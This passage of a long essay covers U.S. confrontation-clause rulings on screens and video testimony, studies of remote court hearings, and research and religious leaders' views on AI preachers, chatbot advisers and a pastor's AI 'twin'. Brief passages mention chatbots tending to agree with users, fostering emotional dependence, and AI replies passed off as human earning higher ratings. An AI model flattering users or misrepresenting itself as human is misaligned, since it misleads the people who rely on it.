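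Scalia dissented, accusing the majority of reducing the right to its purposes and then discarding the right. In his view, the clause guarantees specific procedures, including a face-to-face meeting, that its drafters expected to produce reliable evidence, rather than guaranteeing reliable evidence itself. He imagined a father sent to prison on the word of a daughter he had not seen for months, without ever being in the room when she was asked whether her accusation was true.

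A clearer picture brings a video link closer to satisfying the right if the right is only to have its purposes served, but makes no difference if the right is to the meeting itself.

Scalia also argued that Maryland's aim was to win more convictions, not to protect children, since prosecutors could spare a child by not calling her to testify. But convicting child abusers also protects children, so the two aims are harder to separate than he suggested.

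Mississippi later gave every child witness a right to a screen. Jeffrey Pitts's daughter, who was four when he was tried, had accused him of sexually abusing her. The prosecutor asked for a screen and said the state did not have to "put on any proof" that she needed one. The judge allowed the screen because the statute seemed mandatory. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Pitts v. Mississippi*, a short unsigned opinion issued on 24 November 2025. It held that a legislature's general belief that children need protection cannot replace a judge's finding about the child in the case.

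Mississippi's highest court had considered a screen less serious than the arrangement in *Craig* because everyone stayed in the courtroom. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that both depart from a face-to-face meeting, so both require the same finding. Sharing a room therefore does not count as meeting face to face if the witness cannot see the accused.

Pitts may still not get a new trial. Mississippi can try to show beyond reasonable doubt that the screen did not contribute to the verdict. Under *Coy*, judges must decide this from the rest of the evidence, because nobody can know what the child would have said without the screen. Prosecutors will find this difficult to show in cases that depend mainly on a child's word.

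States can also protect the accused more strongly than the federal constitution does. A month after *Pitts*, the Iowa Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Lynn Lindaman, whose seven-year-old granddaughter had testified against him by closed-circuit television. Laird (2026), in *Divided Iowa Supreme Court reaffirms 2024 decision barring minors' closed-circuit testimony*, reports that the court held 4–2 that one-way video testimony by minors violates the state constitution.

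### Witnesses who hide their faces

A witness can also be in the room, able to see the accused, and still be partly hidden. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes an opinion about *Romero*, an earlier case in which a witness testified in disguise. The judges thought that being present should make a witness accountable to the accused, and that the disguise weakened this accountability. The disguise also hid the witness's manner, which the jury in *Craig* had been able to observe.

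Pandemic masks raised the same problem, though the people wearing them did not intend to hide. In November 2025, in *Smith, Champagne v. the State of Texas*, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals divided over a trial court's policy requiring everyone in the courtroom, including witnesses, to wear a mask. Three judges dissented in an opinion by Schenck (2025).

A Virginia court was more tolerant of a prosecution witness who wanted to cover his facial tattoos. He wore a mask, a do-rag and a hood that left only the area from his nose to the middle of his forehead visible, probably less of his face than jurors would have seen on a video link. The defence objected that jurors could not judge his credibility, but the state's Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, according to LexBlog's *Court of Appeals of Virginia Finds No Confrontation Clause Issue with Witness* (2026).

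### When the witness can see the accused on a screen

*Craig* concerned one-way video. A two-way link lets the witness see the accused as well, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether testimony over such a link amounts to confrontation.

The argument for two-way video testimony began with the 1997 trial of Vincent Gigante, whom federal prosecutors called the boss of New York's Genovese crime family. Peter Savino, a former associate and an important witness, was in the last stages of cancer and living at a secret location under witness protection. A government doctor thought it unsafe for him to travel, though a specialist for the defence said the journey would not threaten his life. The judge let him testify over a video link that allowed him and the people in the courtroom to see and hear each other.

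The Second Circuit, an appeals court for New York and neighbouring states, approved Savino's video testimony. In *United States of America v. Vincent Gigante*, Judge John Walker (1999) held that *Craig*'s strict test did not apply, because the Supreme Court had designed it for links on which the witness could not see the accused. He compared video with a deposition, testimony taken before trial, which prosecutors may use if a witness is too ill to attend. Jurors might hear only a transcript of a deposition, but they could watch Savino. Gigante's lawyer could also see how jurors reacted to Savino before deciding what to ask in cross-examination. Walker still warned against routinely substituting video for testimony in a courtroom, since it might lack some of the ordeal of appearing in person.

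The Supreme Court blocked the proposal to allow two-way video for unavailable witnesses. In *Amendments to Rule 26(b) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, Scalia (2002) could not see how adding a picture in the other direction turned one-way video into real confrontation. "Virtual confrontation might be sufficient to protect virtual constitutional rights", he wrote, but he doubted that it could protect real ones. Justice Stephen Breyer asked how live video could violate the right to confrontation when a court could admit the same witness's deposition without any picture. O'Connor, who had written *Craig*, joined Breyer. Scalia answered that the accused has a right to be in the room when the deposition takes place.

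The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, relied on that answer four years later. Anita Yates and Anton Pusztai faced fraud and drug charges over an internet pharmacy in Alabama. Two witnesses in Australia were willing to testify by video but not to travel, and an American court could not compel them. The court threw out the convictions in *United States of America versus Anita Yates* (Cox, 2006). It applied *Craig* to two-way video and held that the prosecution's wish to present important evidence did not make video necessary. Tjoflat, dissenting in *United States v. Anita Yates*, wrote that the majority's main reason was that prosecutors could have taken depositions instead.

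The link in that trial was also poor. One of the Australians, asked to identify a woman he had met at dinner with Pusztai, could not recognise her even after having the camera zoom in. That probably helped the defence, so bad equipment does not always favour the prosecution. But the judges held that a monitor is "not the same as" a physical meeting, so their decision did not depend on picture quality.

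Walker and Cox protected different people's view of the witness. Live video lets jurors watch the witness testify but denies the accused a meeting in person. A deposition can give the accused that meeting, but jurors may receive only a transcript. Filming the deposition with the accused in the room would let the accused meet the witness and jurors see the testimony, but they would see a recording, and the lawyer could not adjust his questions to their reactions.

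| Arrangement | Accused and witness in one room | Witness can see the accused | Jury can see the witness | How courts treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, as in *Coy* and *Pitts* | Yes | No | Yes | Requires a finding about the particular child |
| One-way video, as in *Craig* | No | No | On a monitor | Requires the same finding, and Iowa forbids it for minors |
| Two-way video | No | On a monitor | On a monitor | Most federal appeals courts that have ruled apply *Craig*; the Second Circuit is more lenient |
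| Transcript of a deposition | Yes, if the accused attends | Yes, if the accused attends | No | Allowed if the witness cannot attend the trial |

The two courts might have agreed about Savino himself. Cox thought Savino's testimony would probably have met *Craig*'s test, because Savino was dying and in hiding and Gigante was too ill to travel to him. The choice of test matters more when the witness has a weaker reason to stay away. In a later New York case, prosecutors called a witness who would have had to cross the country before Covid vaccines were readily available. Arnold & Porter's *Confronting Zoom Testimony* (2023) reports that the judge allowed video and that the Second Circuit upheld this in December 2022. Bays's *United States v. Patterson* (2024) describes video testimony by prosecution witnesses as ordinarily "a nonstarter" in American courts.

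Courts still most readily accept illness as a reason for video testimony. In an unpublished decision on a drug case, the Fifth Circuit (2025) let a witness with a serious medical problem testify over Zoom, after the trial judge had made sure that the technology worked and that both sides could observe and question the witness. Courts are less willing to accept distance as a reason. A ruling posted by Guam Courts allowed video testimony from a medical examiner who had performed the autopsy in a murder case and since moved to Ohio, but the court stressed that it was deciding "narrowly" on unusual facts. Barrett, in *Missouri Supreme Court*, reports that Missouri's judges found a violation when an adult who was not the victim testified by two-way video. According to Criminal Legal News' *Texas Court of Criminal Appeals*, Texas's highest criminal court also found a violation in a sexual assault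 case because the reason for using video was insufficient.

Judge Slaughter, dissenting in the Texas case, *Haggard, James Ray*, argued that *Craig*, which lets judges weigh public policy against the right to confrontation, fits badly with the Supreme Court's decision in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). *Crawford* stopped judges from admitting an absent person's accusations merely because they seemed reliable, and required that the defence have a chance to cross-examine. If *Craig* were abandoned, video testimony could be acceptable under a clause that mainly protects cross-examination, but not under one that requires a physical meeting without exceptions. The justices applied *Craig* in *Pitts* without questioning it.

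### Would the framers have accepted video?

The Supreme Court now decides many constitutional questions by examining the text and its history. In *Much Ado About Virtually Nothing*, Marsh (2026) applied that method to two-way video and concluded that history does not settle the question.

Marsh notes that in drafting the Sixth Amendment in 1789, Congress wrote only "confronted", whereas the constitutions of Massachusetts and New Hampshire promised the accused a meeting with witnesses "face to face". Pennsylvania adopted the same phrase in 1790. Courts of that period also admitted depositions from witnesses who were ill, abroad or far away. When the Supreme Court first discussed the clause at length, in 1895, it described the witness standing face to face with the jury. Marsh infers that the right mainly protects cross-examination and the jury's view of the witness, and that live video serves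 both better than a written deposition does.

The missing phrase is weak evidence, because the drafters may have thought that "confronted" already included it, as Scalia did. Marsh also finds no evidence that they would have rejected video, but there is none that they would have accepted it either. Before the telegraph, a witness who spoke live to a jury had to be in the room, so nobody had to say whether the live speech or the physical presence mattered. Confession manual writers had the same difficulty with the telephone.

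A blog post on a different confrontation dispute, *Franklin v. New York* (2025), gives a reason to read the history more strictly. It describes the clause as a rule about how witnesses testify, and says they had testified face to face for hundreds of years before the amendment. On that view, what Congress wrote in 1789 matters less than the practice it was preserving. But even this post accepts that a deposition might be enough when a witness cannot come to trial.

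### Where the accused and the judge sit

A court that wants to separate a witness from the accused can move either of them. Maryland moved the children and kept Craig in the courtroom with the judge and jury. The Iowa law behind *Coy* also allowed a judge to put the accused in an adjacent room, where he could see and hear the child and consult his lawyer. Scalia's reasoning would presumably rule this out too, because the child still would not see the person she was accusing. Maryland did not allow its procedure when defendants represented themselves, presumably because they would have had to join the child in the room to ask questions.

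The accused's right to attend the trial has limits too. *Craig* cites an earlier decision that let a judge remove a disruptive defendant. Rule-makers have also been more willing to let defendants appear by video before trial. The agenda of the Criminal Rules Advisory Committee (2002) shows that Congress had proposals for video at initial appearances and arraignments, where defendants hear the charges and enter a plea, in the same year that the Supreme Court blocked video testimony. The two were probably treated differently because no witness testifies against the defendant at those hearings.

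The choice of room can matter too. The Alabama courtroom in the *Yates* case had no video equipment, so the judge temporarily moved the trial to a conference room in the prosecutors' office. The defendants dropped their objection on appeal, but Cox wrote that the court was still concerned that jurors might easily think the side hosting the trial has the judge's approval.

Video links sometimes give judges a better view of witnesses. Marsh cites a Tennessee judge who normally sees witnesses from the side because of where the bench stands, and who found that Zoom let her see their faces. Her experience supports using video to observe witnesses, but it does not address Scalia's concern about how the accused's presence affects the witness.

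### Distance, cost and fear

The confrontation right applies only to criminal prosecutions. In federal civil trials, a judge can admit remote testimony under Rule 43(a). The criminal proposal that the Supreme Court rejected in 2002 was modelled partly on this rule. If a customer had sued the Alabama pharmacy for damages, a judge could have considered letting the same two Australians testify by video. Their evidence would have been no more reliable, but the defendants would have risked money rather than prison.

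Supporters of video in criminal trials argue that requiring witnesses to appear in person can deprive a court of evidence. New York's highest court allowed video testimony from an 80-year-old witness who would have had to travel from California. When the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2010, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the question was important and that *Craig* did not obviously answer it. *Proposed Amendments to Fed. R. Crim. P. 26*, a prosecutor's essay on the 2002 proposal, called the potential benefits "too large to ignore".

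Breyer thought that video could make trials fairer and more efficient, and that the accused would benefit too. The confrontation right does not restrict witnesses for the defence, but he warned that without a rule some judges would hesitate to let them testify by video. Scalia replied that the accused could always agree to video. His reply addresses consent better than it addresses the concern that judges would hesitate.

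Cost is the weakest reason for overriding the accused's objection to video testimony. The government chooses to prosecute and can usually pay for a witness's flight, while the accused may lose years of freedom. Cost is a better reason to use video when both sides agree to it, or when the witness's evidence is not in dispute.

The 2002 proposal also tried to deal with pressure on the witness, the problem that troubled lawyers about video wills. It suggested sending a court official to sit with the witness and make sure nobody off camera was influencing the answers, as the court had done in Gigante's trial. This protects against coaching, but it adds to the cost and requires someone to be with the witness in person.

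The strict view is harder to defend when witnesses are afraid. Scalia argued in *Craig* that the clause exists to put witnesses under the accused's sometimes hostile gaze, so being unable to bear that gaze cannot excuse them from it. Otherwise, he wrote, courts might have to accept unsworn testimony from people unable to risk a perjury charge. But some witnesses have reason to fear for their lives. Savino, for example, testified on a screen to the jury that convicted Gigante of conspiring to murder him.

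## What changes when people are apart, or when a machine takes the role?

In the confrontation cases, Justice Scalia expected witnesses to find it harder to lie about someone to his face, and Justice Breyer expected video to make trials fairer. Researchers have tested some predictions like these, mostly in courts, which keep records of their decisions. The court studies vary where people are but keep every role human. Other researchers have varied who or what fills the role, studying robots that preach and programs that console.

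The studies also measure different things. Some measure outcomes, such as bail amounts and deportation orders. Others measure how much people value a human source by asking them to rate messages labelled "human" or "AI", and surveys measure what people approve of. These results can differ because people may dislike a procedure that does them no harm.

### Bail by closed-circuit television

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, moved most of its felony bail hearings to closed-circuit television on 1 June 1999. The defendant sat in a basement room of the court building and appeared on monitors in the courtroom. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) analysed 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007. Homicide and serious sexual assault cases, less than 3% of the total, kept live hearings and served as a comparison group.

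In the cases that moved to video, average bail rose immediately by about $21,000, or 51%, after adjusting for inflation, and it did not fall back. Refusals of bail fell by only about 1%, so the increase was not simply due to judges setting high bail where they would once have refused it. In the cases that kept live hearings, bail rose by 13%, which could have been chance. Given the standard error of that estimate, a rise of much more than 30% is unlikely.

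This is good evidence that the new procedure hurt defendants, but it does not show that distance was the reason. The picture was black and white, with such poor contrast that dark-skinned defendants were hard to see. A defendant who looked at the judge on his monitor was looking away from the camera, so he seemed to avoid eye contact. His lawyer was in the courtroom, usually had not met him before, and could not whisper to him. Hearings took about thirty seconds. The county had also moved these hearings from local courts to one central building only months before, which may account for part of the rise.

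Diamond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Douglas Colbert and others provided lawyers for randomly chosen defendants whose bail reviews were held by video. Those defendants were more likely to have their bail reduced or to be released on a promise to return. Some of the harm in Cook County may therefore have come from poor legal help, which a court could improve without bringing defendants into the courtroom.

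Bowman had brought the lawsuit challenging the video hearings, so he had a stake in the result. The county returned to live hearings in December 2008, within days after the lawyers in the case saw the preliminary findings.

### People who stop arguing

Appearing by video can also change what a person does. Eagly (2015), in *Remote Adjudication in Immigration*, studied 153,835 cases in which American immigration judges decided whether to deport detained adults. Those who appeared by video were more likely to be deported, but judges did not turn down their applications to stay in the country significantly more often. The gap opened before judges ruled on those applications. In the cities that used both formats most, detainees who appeared in person were 90% more likely to apply and 35% more likely to find a lawyer.

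Whether a case was heard by video depended mainly on where the detention centre was and whether the courtroom had the equipment; judges did not send weak cases to video. But a detention centre far from a court may also be far from lawyers, which could reduce applications whatever the format. Eagly controlled for the judge, the detainee's nationality, the type of charge and whether the detainee had a lawyer, but she acknowledges that her study is observational.

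The similar grant rates are also weaker evidence of equal treatment than they appear. If video discourages people with doubtful claims from applying, the remaining applicants will have stronger claims on average, so a judge who grants those claims at the usual rate is applying a stricter standard.

Eagly's interviews suggest why detainees might give up. A representative of the immigration judges' association told her that people on video see the judge as "a big, disembodied head on the television" and do not always understand that they are in court. This somewhat supports the idea, found in the law of wills, that a formal setting makes people take an act seriously.

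Video remains common in these courts. GAO's *Immigration Courts* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, counted nearly six million hearings in the four years to September 2025. About 37% of all hearings and 73% of detainees' hearings were remote. The judges and lawyers interviewed generally liked remote hearings, though some judges found it easier to assess credibility in person. The auditors did not interview people facing deportation or compare outcomes, so the report cannot show whether Eagly's pattern has continued.

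### Results since the pandemic

When courts moved online in 2020, researchers gained many more cases to compare, and their results are mixed. In *Judging at a Distance*, Hemrajani and Hobert (2026) examined 2020 traffic cases in three Arkansas courthouses and found that judges dismissed fewer charges by video. The difference shrank when all the litigants used the same technology, which suggests that unequal equipment caused part of it.

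In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *The impact of remote hearings on the Crown Court* (2023) compared remote hearings with similar ones held in person. Legal Futures' *Remote hearings have “no impact” on outcomes of Crown Court cases* reports that the ministry found few meaningful differences in pleas or verdicts. But the study counted a hearing as remote if anyone joined by telephone or video. Transform Justice, a charity, objected that this does not answer the main question of whether it matters that the defendant is on a screen. If many of the remote participants were lawyers, the average could hide an effect of defendants appearing remotely.

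A study by PPIC, a California research institute, found the opposite of the Cook County result. It found that California courts using remote hearings were more likely to give some defendants fines or probation instead of jail for minor crimes.

One possible reason is that being seen can also count against people. Prescott (2020) compared online and face-to-face handling of minor civil offences in state courts and found that face-to-face outcomes varied with the litigant's age and race, even when other factors were equal. In-person hearings are therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring how video distorts hearings.

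Utah's courts ran a randomised trial in Salt Lake County, reported in *Litigant Empowerment Through Choice* (LaGratta, Danser and Greiner, 2024). They used case numbers to assign divorce and custody cases to remote or in-person hearings. Most litigants had no lawyer. Halfway through the trial, 84% of those who attended in person said the court had treated them fairly, compared with 65% of those who attended remotely. Several remote litigants complained that they had not had a chance to speak. The two groups missed hearings about equally often.

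Only about sixty people in each group, or a fifth of those eligible, had answered, so the true gap could plausibly be between about 4 and 34 percentage points. People in the courtroom answered on a tablet before leaving, while remote litigants received an email afterwards, and this difference may also have affected their answers. The trial ended in 2025, but NCSC's *How hearing mediums impact family law cases* describes the data as still under analysis.

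Litigants may feel less heard on a screen and still prefer to attend court that way. *Accessing Justice with Zoom* (2023), a study of civil courts in Indiana, surveyed about 2,400 people, most of them without lawyers. The Indiana Citizen reports that they preferred to attend online, although the study's lead researcher had expected them to prefer attending in person. LaGratta and colleagues point out that Indiana's judges had chosen which hearings to hold remotely and adapted them, for example by using breakout rooms for mediation.

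There is much less evidence about worship. The American Muslim jurists feared that people who prayed at home would never come back. That prediction can be tested, but not with attendance at one synagogue's online minyan during a pandemic. A proper test would compare congregations that kept their remote services after reopening with similar ones that dropped them.

### Does facing someone make lying harder?

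None of these court studies tests Scalia's claim about lying, but experiments with mock jurors come closer. According to Diamond and colleagues, mock jurors thought child witnesses were more honest, accurate, intelligent and attractive when they saw them in the room rather than on a monitor. Legal Aid DC's *Outcomes of Remote Hearings Must Be Studied by Courts* describes a 2008 Swedish study in which mock jurors also thought live witnesses were more honest than those on video.

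These experiments measure whether jurors believe a witness, but Scalia's claim is about how the witness behaves. To test it, researchers would have to know the truth, vary only whether the witness can see the accused, and count the lies. Even then, a volunteer lying about something trivial may not behave like a witness who accuses a neighbour of assault. Nor could researchers ethically persuade a child to make a false accusation of abuse.

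The experiments raise a difficulty for defendants who insist on confrontation. If people seem more honest in person whether or not they are telling the truth, a live accuser will be more persuasive than one on a screen. A defendant might then do better if his accuser testified by video, as long as he was in the courtroom himself. Scalia would answer that a liar who has to face the defendant will falter and lose that advantage. He may be right, but the higher ratings for live witnesses are not evidence of this.

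### Robot preachers

In 2019 a Buddhist temple in Japan began using Mindar, a robot made to look like the deity of mercy, to give sermons. Jackson, Yam and colleagues published three studies of robot and AI preachers in 2023. *Robot Preachers Get Less Respect, Fewer Donations* describes a survey of 398 people who had heard a sermon from either Mindar or a human priest. Cosmos describes the other two studies. In one, 239 visitors to a temple received five Singapore dollars to keep or donate. Those who had heard a robot preach found it slightly less credible than those who had heard a human found the human, and they gave less. In the other, 274 American Christians read a sermon that Jackson had written. Those who believed an AI had written it rated it less credible.

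According to PsyPost, Jackson's explanation is that religious leaders need to show that they believe what they preach, and people do not think a robot can believe anything. The temple studies fit this explanation, but visitors may also have disliked the robot's voice or movements. The online study is better evidence because only the supposed author changed, but it tested a single sermon, read once by strangers. Nordot adds that the researchers did not look for ways to make robots more credible, and Mindar is older than the chatbots that people now talk to every day.

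Judging by these results, listeners on average also care about the old objection that a machine recites without meaning the words. But al-Kasani rejected the parrot's recitation because the parrot was not a competent reciter, and the recitation would not have counted even if listeners had found it deeply moving. Donations and ratings can therefore show whether a robot would keep a congregation, but not whether its recitation is valid.

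### The same reply under another name

Language models have since made it easy to study how readers respond to a reply's stated author separately from its wording. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants read sympathetic replies written by AI. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. This effect held across different models and reply lengths, and came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People who suspected AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also rated it lower.

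Some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a reply from a person rather than get one from a chatbot at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people rate AI's words as more empathic than human words, but rate the same words lower when they think AI produced them.

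The label effect shows that people value sympathy partly for its source, since the words stay the same. They may want to know that someone spent time on them or felt something. This is similar to Reisner's point that a voice cannot replace a hand on the shoulder, though here the person offering sympathy is also at a distance.

But the experiments vary only what people believe about who wrote the reply. A machine's reply falsely labeled as human earned the higher rating, so on this measure a convincing deception would work as well as a person. An institution that wants the benefit without deceiving anyone needs a human in the role. The ratings also come from brief text exchanges, so they don't show whether a person or a machine would help a grieving person more over a year.

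### Jobs that people would keep human

*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults which of 940 occupations AI should not fill. Respondents rated each job twice, first with AI as it was in 2025 and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. Better performance made no difference for a small group of occupations that included clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

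*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, found that respondents objected much more to AI replacing people than to AI helping them. Between 94% and 96% supported using AI to aid human work.

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings, which works out to only about 25 people per job, so the pattern across occupations is more reliable than the result for any one of them. The superior AI was also hypothetical, and people may answer differently once they have met a machine that does the work.

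A general dislike of AI may explain some of the opposition. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses research by de Mello and colleagues, who found that moral objections to AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions reflected one underlying attitude. That attitude can explain why some people object more than others, but not why the same public accepts automated cashiers and rejects automated clergy.

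Someone who believes that only an ordained priest can absolve would be reasoning consistently in refusing a machine, even a cheaper and more eloquent one. Indifference to consequences therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are feeling and not thinking, although the blog treats it as a sign that they are.

In a registered experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) plan to ask about 1,500 Americans how much more accurate, fair or cheap an AI judge would have to be before they accepted it, with and without human oversight. The answers should show whether such improvements could overcome opposition to AI judges.

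### Reasons that no experiment could test

Researchers cannot test some of the reasons for requiring presence. Some Catholics, for example, doubt that absolution by telephone is valid, but they do not claim that the caller will feel less relieved. Researchers could compare how penitents feel or behave after confessing by telephone and in person, but they could not detect whether God had forgiven them.

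The rule that a minyan must be in one place rests on a comparison with the Passover lamb, so attendance figures could not refute it. They could still be relevant to Reisner's account of the rule's purpose. He worried that online services would reward people for staying apart, and there would be less reason for that worry if the services led people to gather in person more often.

Evidence could weaken O'Connor's position in *Craig* more than Scalia's. Research could show that she was wrong to think the children's testimony reliable. If researchers found that witnesses lie just as often face to face as they do remotely, Scalia would lose one of his arguments for the right to confrontation, but he could still say that the accused is entitled to face the witness anyway.

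## Which religious roles have been closed to AI, and on what grounds?

The survey by Friis and Riley treated clergy as a single occupation, but clergy inform people about texts and rules, advise them, preach, decide questions of religious law, lead prayer and perform rites. Religious leaders who have commented on AI mostly welcome it as a source of information and reject its use to perform rites. They are less settled about the roles in between, especially giving advice.

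Few of their comments are official rulings. The Vatican set out its view in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on human and artificial intelligence. Pope Leo XIV followed it with an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on labour. Such documents set out Church teaching, but they do not usually change the canon law on whether a sacrament is valid.

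The Russian Orthodox Church is still forming its position. On 22 October 2026, RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the church's Synod had told its commission on bioethics and high technology to develop one. Several Russian clergy and church officials had already given journalists their own views.

### Informing and teaching

Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI*, quotes Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk who thinks AI may help with information, training and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality". Many Hindus believe that people need a guru to reach moksha, liberation from the cycle of birth and death. On Sarvapriyananda's view, a chatbot could not be a guru even if it explained every verse of scripture correctly.

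The founder of one such chatbot makes a modest claim for it. Vikas Sahu's GitaGPT answers questions using the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, and is free to use. Sahu calls it an "AI spiritual companion" and says he would not discourage anyone from finding a human guru, according to Bharath (2026), in *Need spiritual guidance?*

Evgenia Zhukovskaya, a member of the Russian bioethics commission, told Vesti (2026) that the church should learn to use AI as an auxiliary tool but not make it a teacher and mentor. In July, church spokesman Vakhtang Kipshidze similarly told the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) that the church saw no fundamental threat in a tool that people use responsibly and ethically, but saw danger in AI taking a person's place. He also mentioned people who already worship AI as a "quasi-religious" superintelligence.

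The Vatican also warns against worshipping AI. A passage of the 2025 note, reprinted in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), describes AI as a creation of human hands that people must never credit with "undue worth", then quotes a biblical attack on idols.

The Vatican accepts that AI can give students tailored support and immediate feedback, provided that it works within an existing relationship between teacher and student. It warns that AI programs sometimes invent information and that students may come to depend on them. It also says in its note that teachers set an example and show care, and that their physical presence creates a relationship "that AI cannot replicate".

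The Vatican's reason combines the teacher's physical presence with the teacher's being human. If students mainly need someone who cares about them, a human teacher on a video call may be closer to what the Vatican wants than a robot that is physically in the classroom. The passage is about education in general, but the same question would arise in a class preparing children for their first confession.

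### Advice at any hour

Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, lost her 27-year-old niece in a car crash in 2024. She arranged for her grieving sister to see a well-known guru. According to Bharath, the guru said the death was the work of karma and advised the sister to use it to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan thought this was cruel. The family turned to chatbots, which they found less judgmental. They have since found a compassionate guru, but he has limited time, and a chatbot is always available.

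Some gurus now offer chatbots. Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, has an app that answers questions from a database of his teachings, and the self-help teacher Deepak Chopra has a "Digital Deepak" based on decades of his talks and writings. These teachers have not closed the advisory role to AI, though letting a program answer questions does not necessarily mean saying that it can do everything a guru does.

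Critics told Bharath that AI lacks a guru's lived experience, wisdom and ethical accountability. Researchers add that chatbots tend to agree with users, while spiritual growth may require someone to challenge them. The lack of challenge matters more for a man looking for an excuse to abandon his family than for a mother in the first weeks of grief. A human guru had already challenged Vaidyanathan's sister, and it made things worse. But a chatbot that comforts her in the first week may be a poor guide a year later. *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance* (Barone, 2026) also reports experts' warnings that people can become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

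The Vatican holds that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy. It argues that emotions involve the whole person, including the body, and that empathy means grasping another person's experience, sometimes from their silence. The experiments on sympathetic replies cannot test this claim, because they measured how readers felt about the words and who they thought wrote them.

The note says AI can do good in personal life if it helps people form genuine connections with one another. But if technology replaces people's relationships with God and others, they risk exchanging a real relationship for "a lifeless image". By this standard, a chatbot would do good by persuading a lonely person to call a priest, but not by becoming that person's only confidant.

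### A pastor's double

A pastor in the San Francisco Bay Area built a chatbot that is a difficult case for this test. *Your Congregation Does Not Need a Second You* (Levenstrong, 2026) recounts the story from a New York Times profile. The pastor trained an AI "twin" on almost two million words of his sermons, podcasts, books, text messages and emails, and it imitates his voice. The public has been able to use it on his website and Facebook page for months. Hundreds of people have talked to it, and use reportedly peaks around 11 p.m.

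After church one day, the pastor shook a young woman's hand, then watched her walk to her car and start chatting with the twin ten feet away from him. He later said he didn't know why she hadn't just asked him.

Levenstrong objects that a pastor who builds such a twin must believe that an imitation of himself would help a struggling person more than another human being would, which he calls hubris. The criticism fits the woman in the car park better than the people who write at eleven at night, since many of them may have nobody else to talk to then. A pastor could believe that his twin is better than nothing without believing that it is better than a friend. The woman's choice is still awkward for the pastor, because it shows that people may use a program meant for the hours when he is asleep even when he is standing nearby. She may have found it easier to ask a machine an embarrassing question,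 but doing so would not bring her any closer to her pastor.

The messages and emails used to train a pastor's AI twin may contain things that members of his congregation told him in confidence. Even if the twin never repeats them, those people did not necessarily agree to their use in training.

### Preaching in someone else's voice

Unlike a recording of the pastor, his AI twin can express opinions in his voice that he has never considered. The Vatican says people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person. The twin seems to meet that standard if users know it is an AI, but they may still be unsure whether the pastor agrees with what it tells them.

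According to the note, people who use AI for a task and follow its results are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. The pastor would therefore be responsible for the twin's advice, although he could hardly read all its conversations with hundreds of people.

Some machines preach without a living preacher behind them. According to the headline of Anis's article, millions are listening to AI figures that look like religious teachers. A listener who mistakes one for a real monk or imam has been deceived, even if the teaching is sound. The Japanese temple that let the robot Mindar give sermons avoided this problem because nobody could mistake the robot for a priest. The temple's decision did not bind other Buddhists.

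Using AI to draft a sermon is different, because a human preacher can correct the draft, decide whether to believe it and answer questions afterwards. If the preacher reads it out without thinking, a person still fills the role, though the congregation loses much of what it might want from a person, including some sign that the preacher believes the message.

In Islam the Friday sermon is also part of an act of worship. The American Muslim jurists let people at home benefit from a streamed sermon. Similarly, a Muslim might learn from a machine's sermon even if it could not serve as the Friday sermon.

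### Deciding questions of religious law

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her wedding by telephone was valid in Islamic law. If it tells her that the Fiqh Academy and Ibn Baz gave different answers, it is only informing her. To tell her whether she is married, it would have to do a jurist's work by choosing between those authorities and applying the chosen rule to the facts of her wedding. Her right to remarry or inherit might depend on the answer.

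A jurist can issue a fatwa without meeting the person who asked for it. Muslims have long read fatwas by scholars they will never see, and Islamweb answers questions from strangers online. The case against fatwas from a machine therefore has to rest on the need for a qualified person who reaches the judgment and takes responsibility for it, rather than on distance.

In a note, the Vatican argues that only human beings are moral agents, because only they act freely, follow a conscience and accept the consequences of their decisions. It concludes that decisions about medical treatment must always remain with a human being. This argument is about technology in general, not religious courts, but it extends easily to a tribunal deciding whether someone is married.

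In Conservative Judaism, Nevins's ruling that a machine cannot perform a religious duty does not clearly settle whether it may answer a legal question, because answering a question is not the same as carrying out a ritual. An AI system could draft a responsum, but the draft would have no standing until at least six rabbis on the law committee voted for it. This rule protects human judgment only if the rabbis read the draft critically, since they could satisfy it by approving whatever a trusted program produced, which would in effect leave the decision to the program.

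### Leading prayer

Older rulings already close part of the imam's role to AI. The Egyptian mufti Muhammad Khater required the imam to be among the worshippers, so a program on a distant server could not lead the Friday prayer through a loudspeaker. Excluding a robot standing in the front row would require a different reason, such as the Hanafi rule that a reciter must be competent.

Nevins's responsum for Conservative Jews would exclude a robot prayer leader, even one that sang beautifully and made no mistakes, because a prayer leader often fulfils a duty for others. Unlike most comments on chatbots, the responsum is an official position of a religious movement.

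### Confession to a machine

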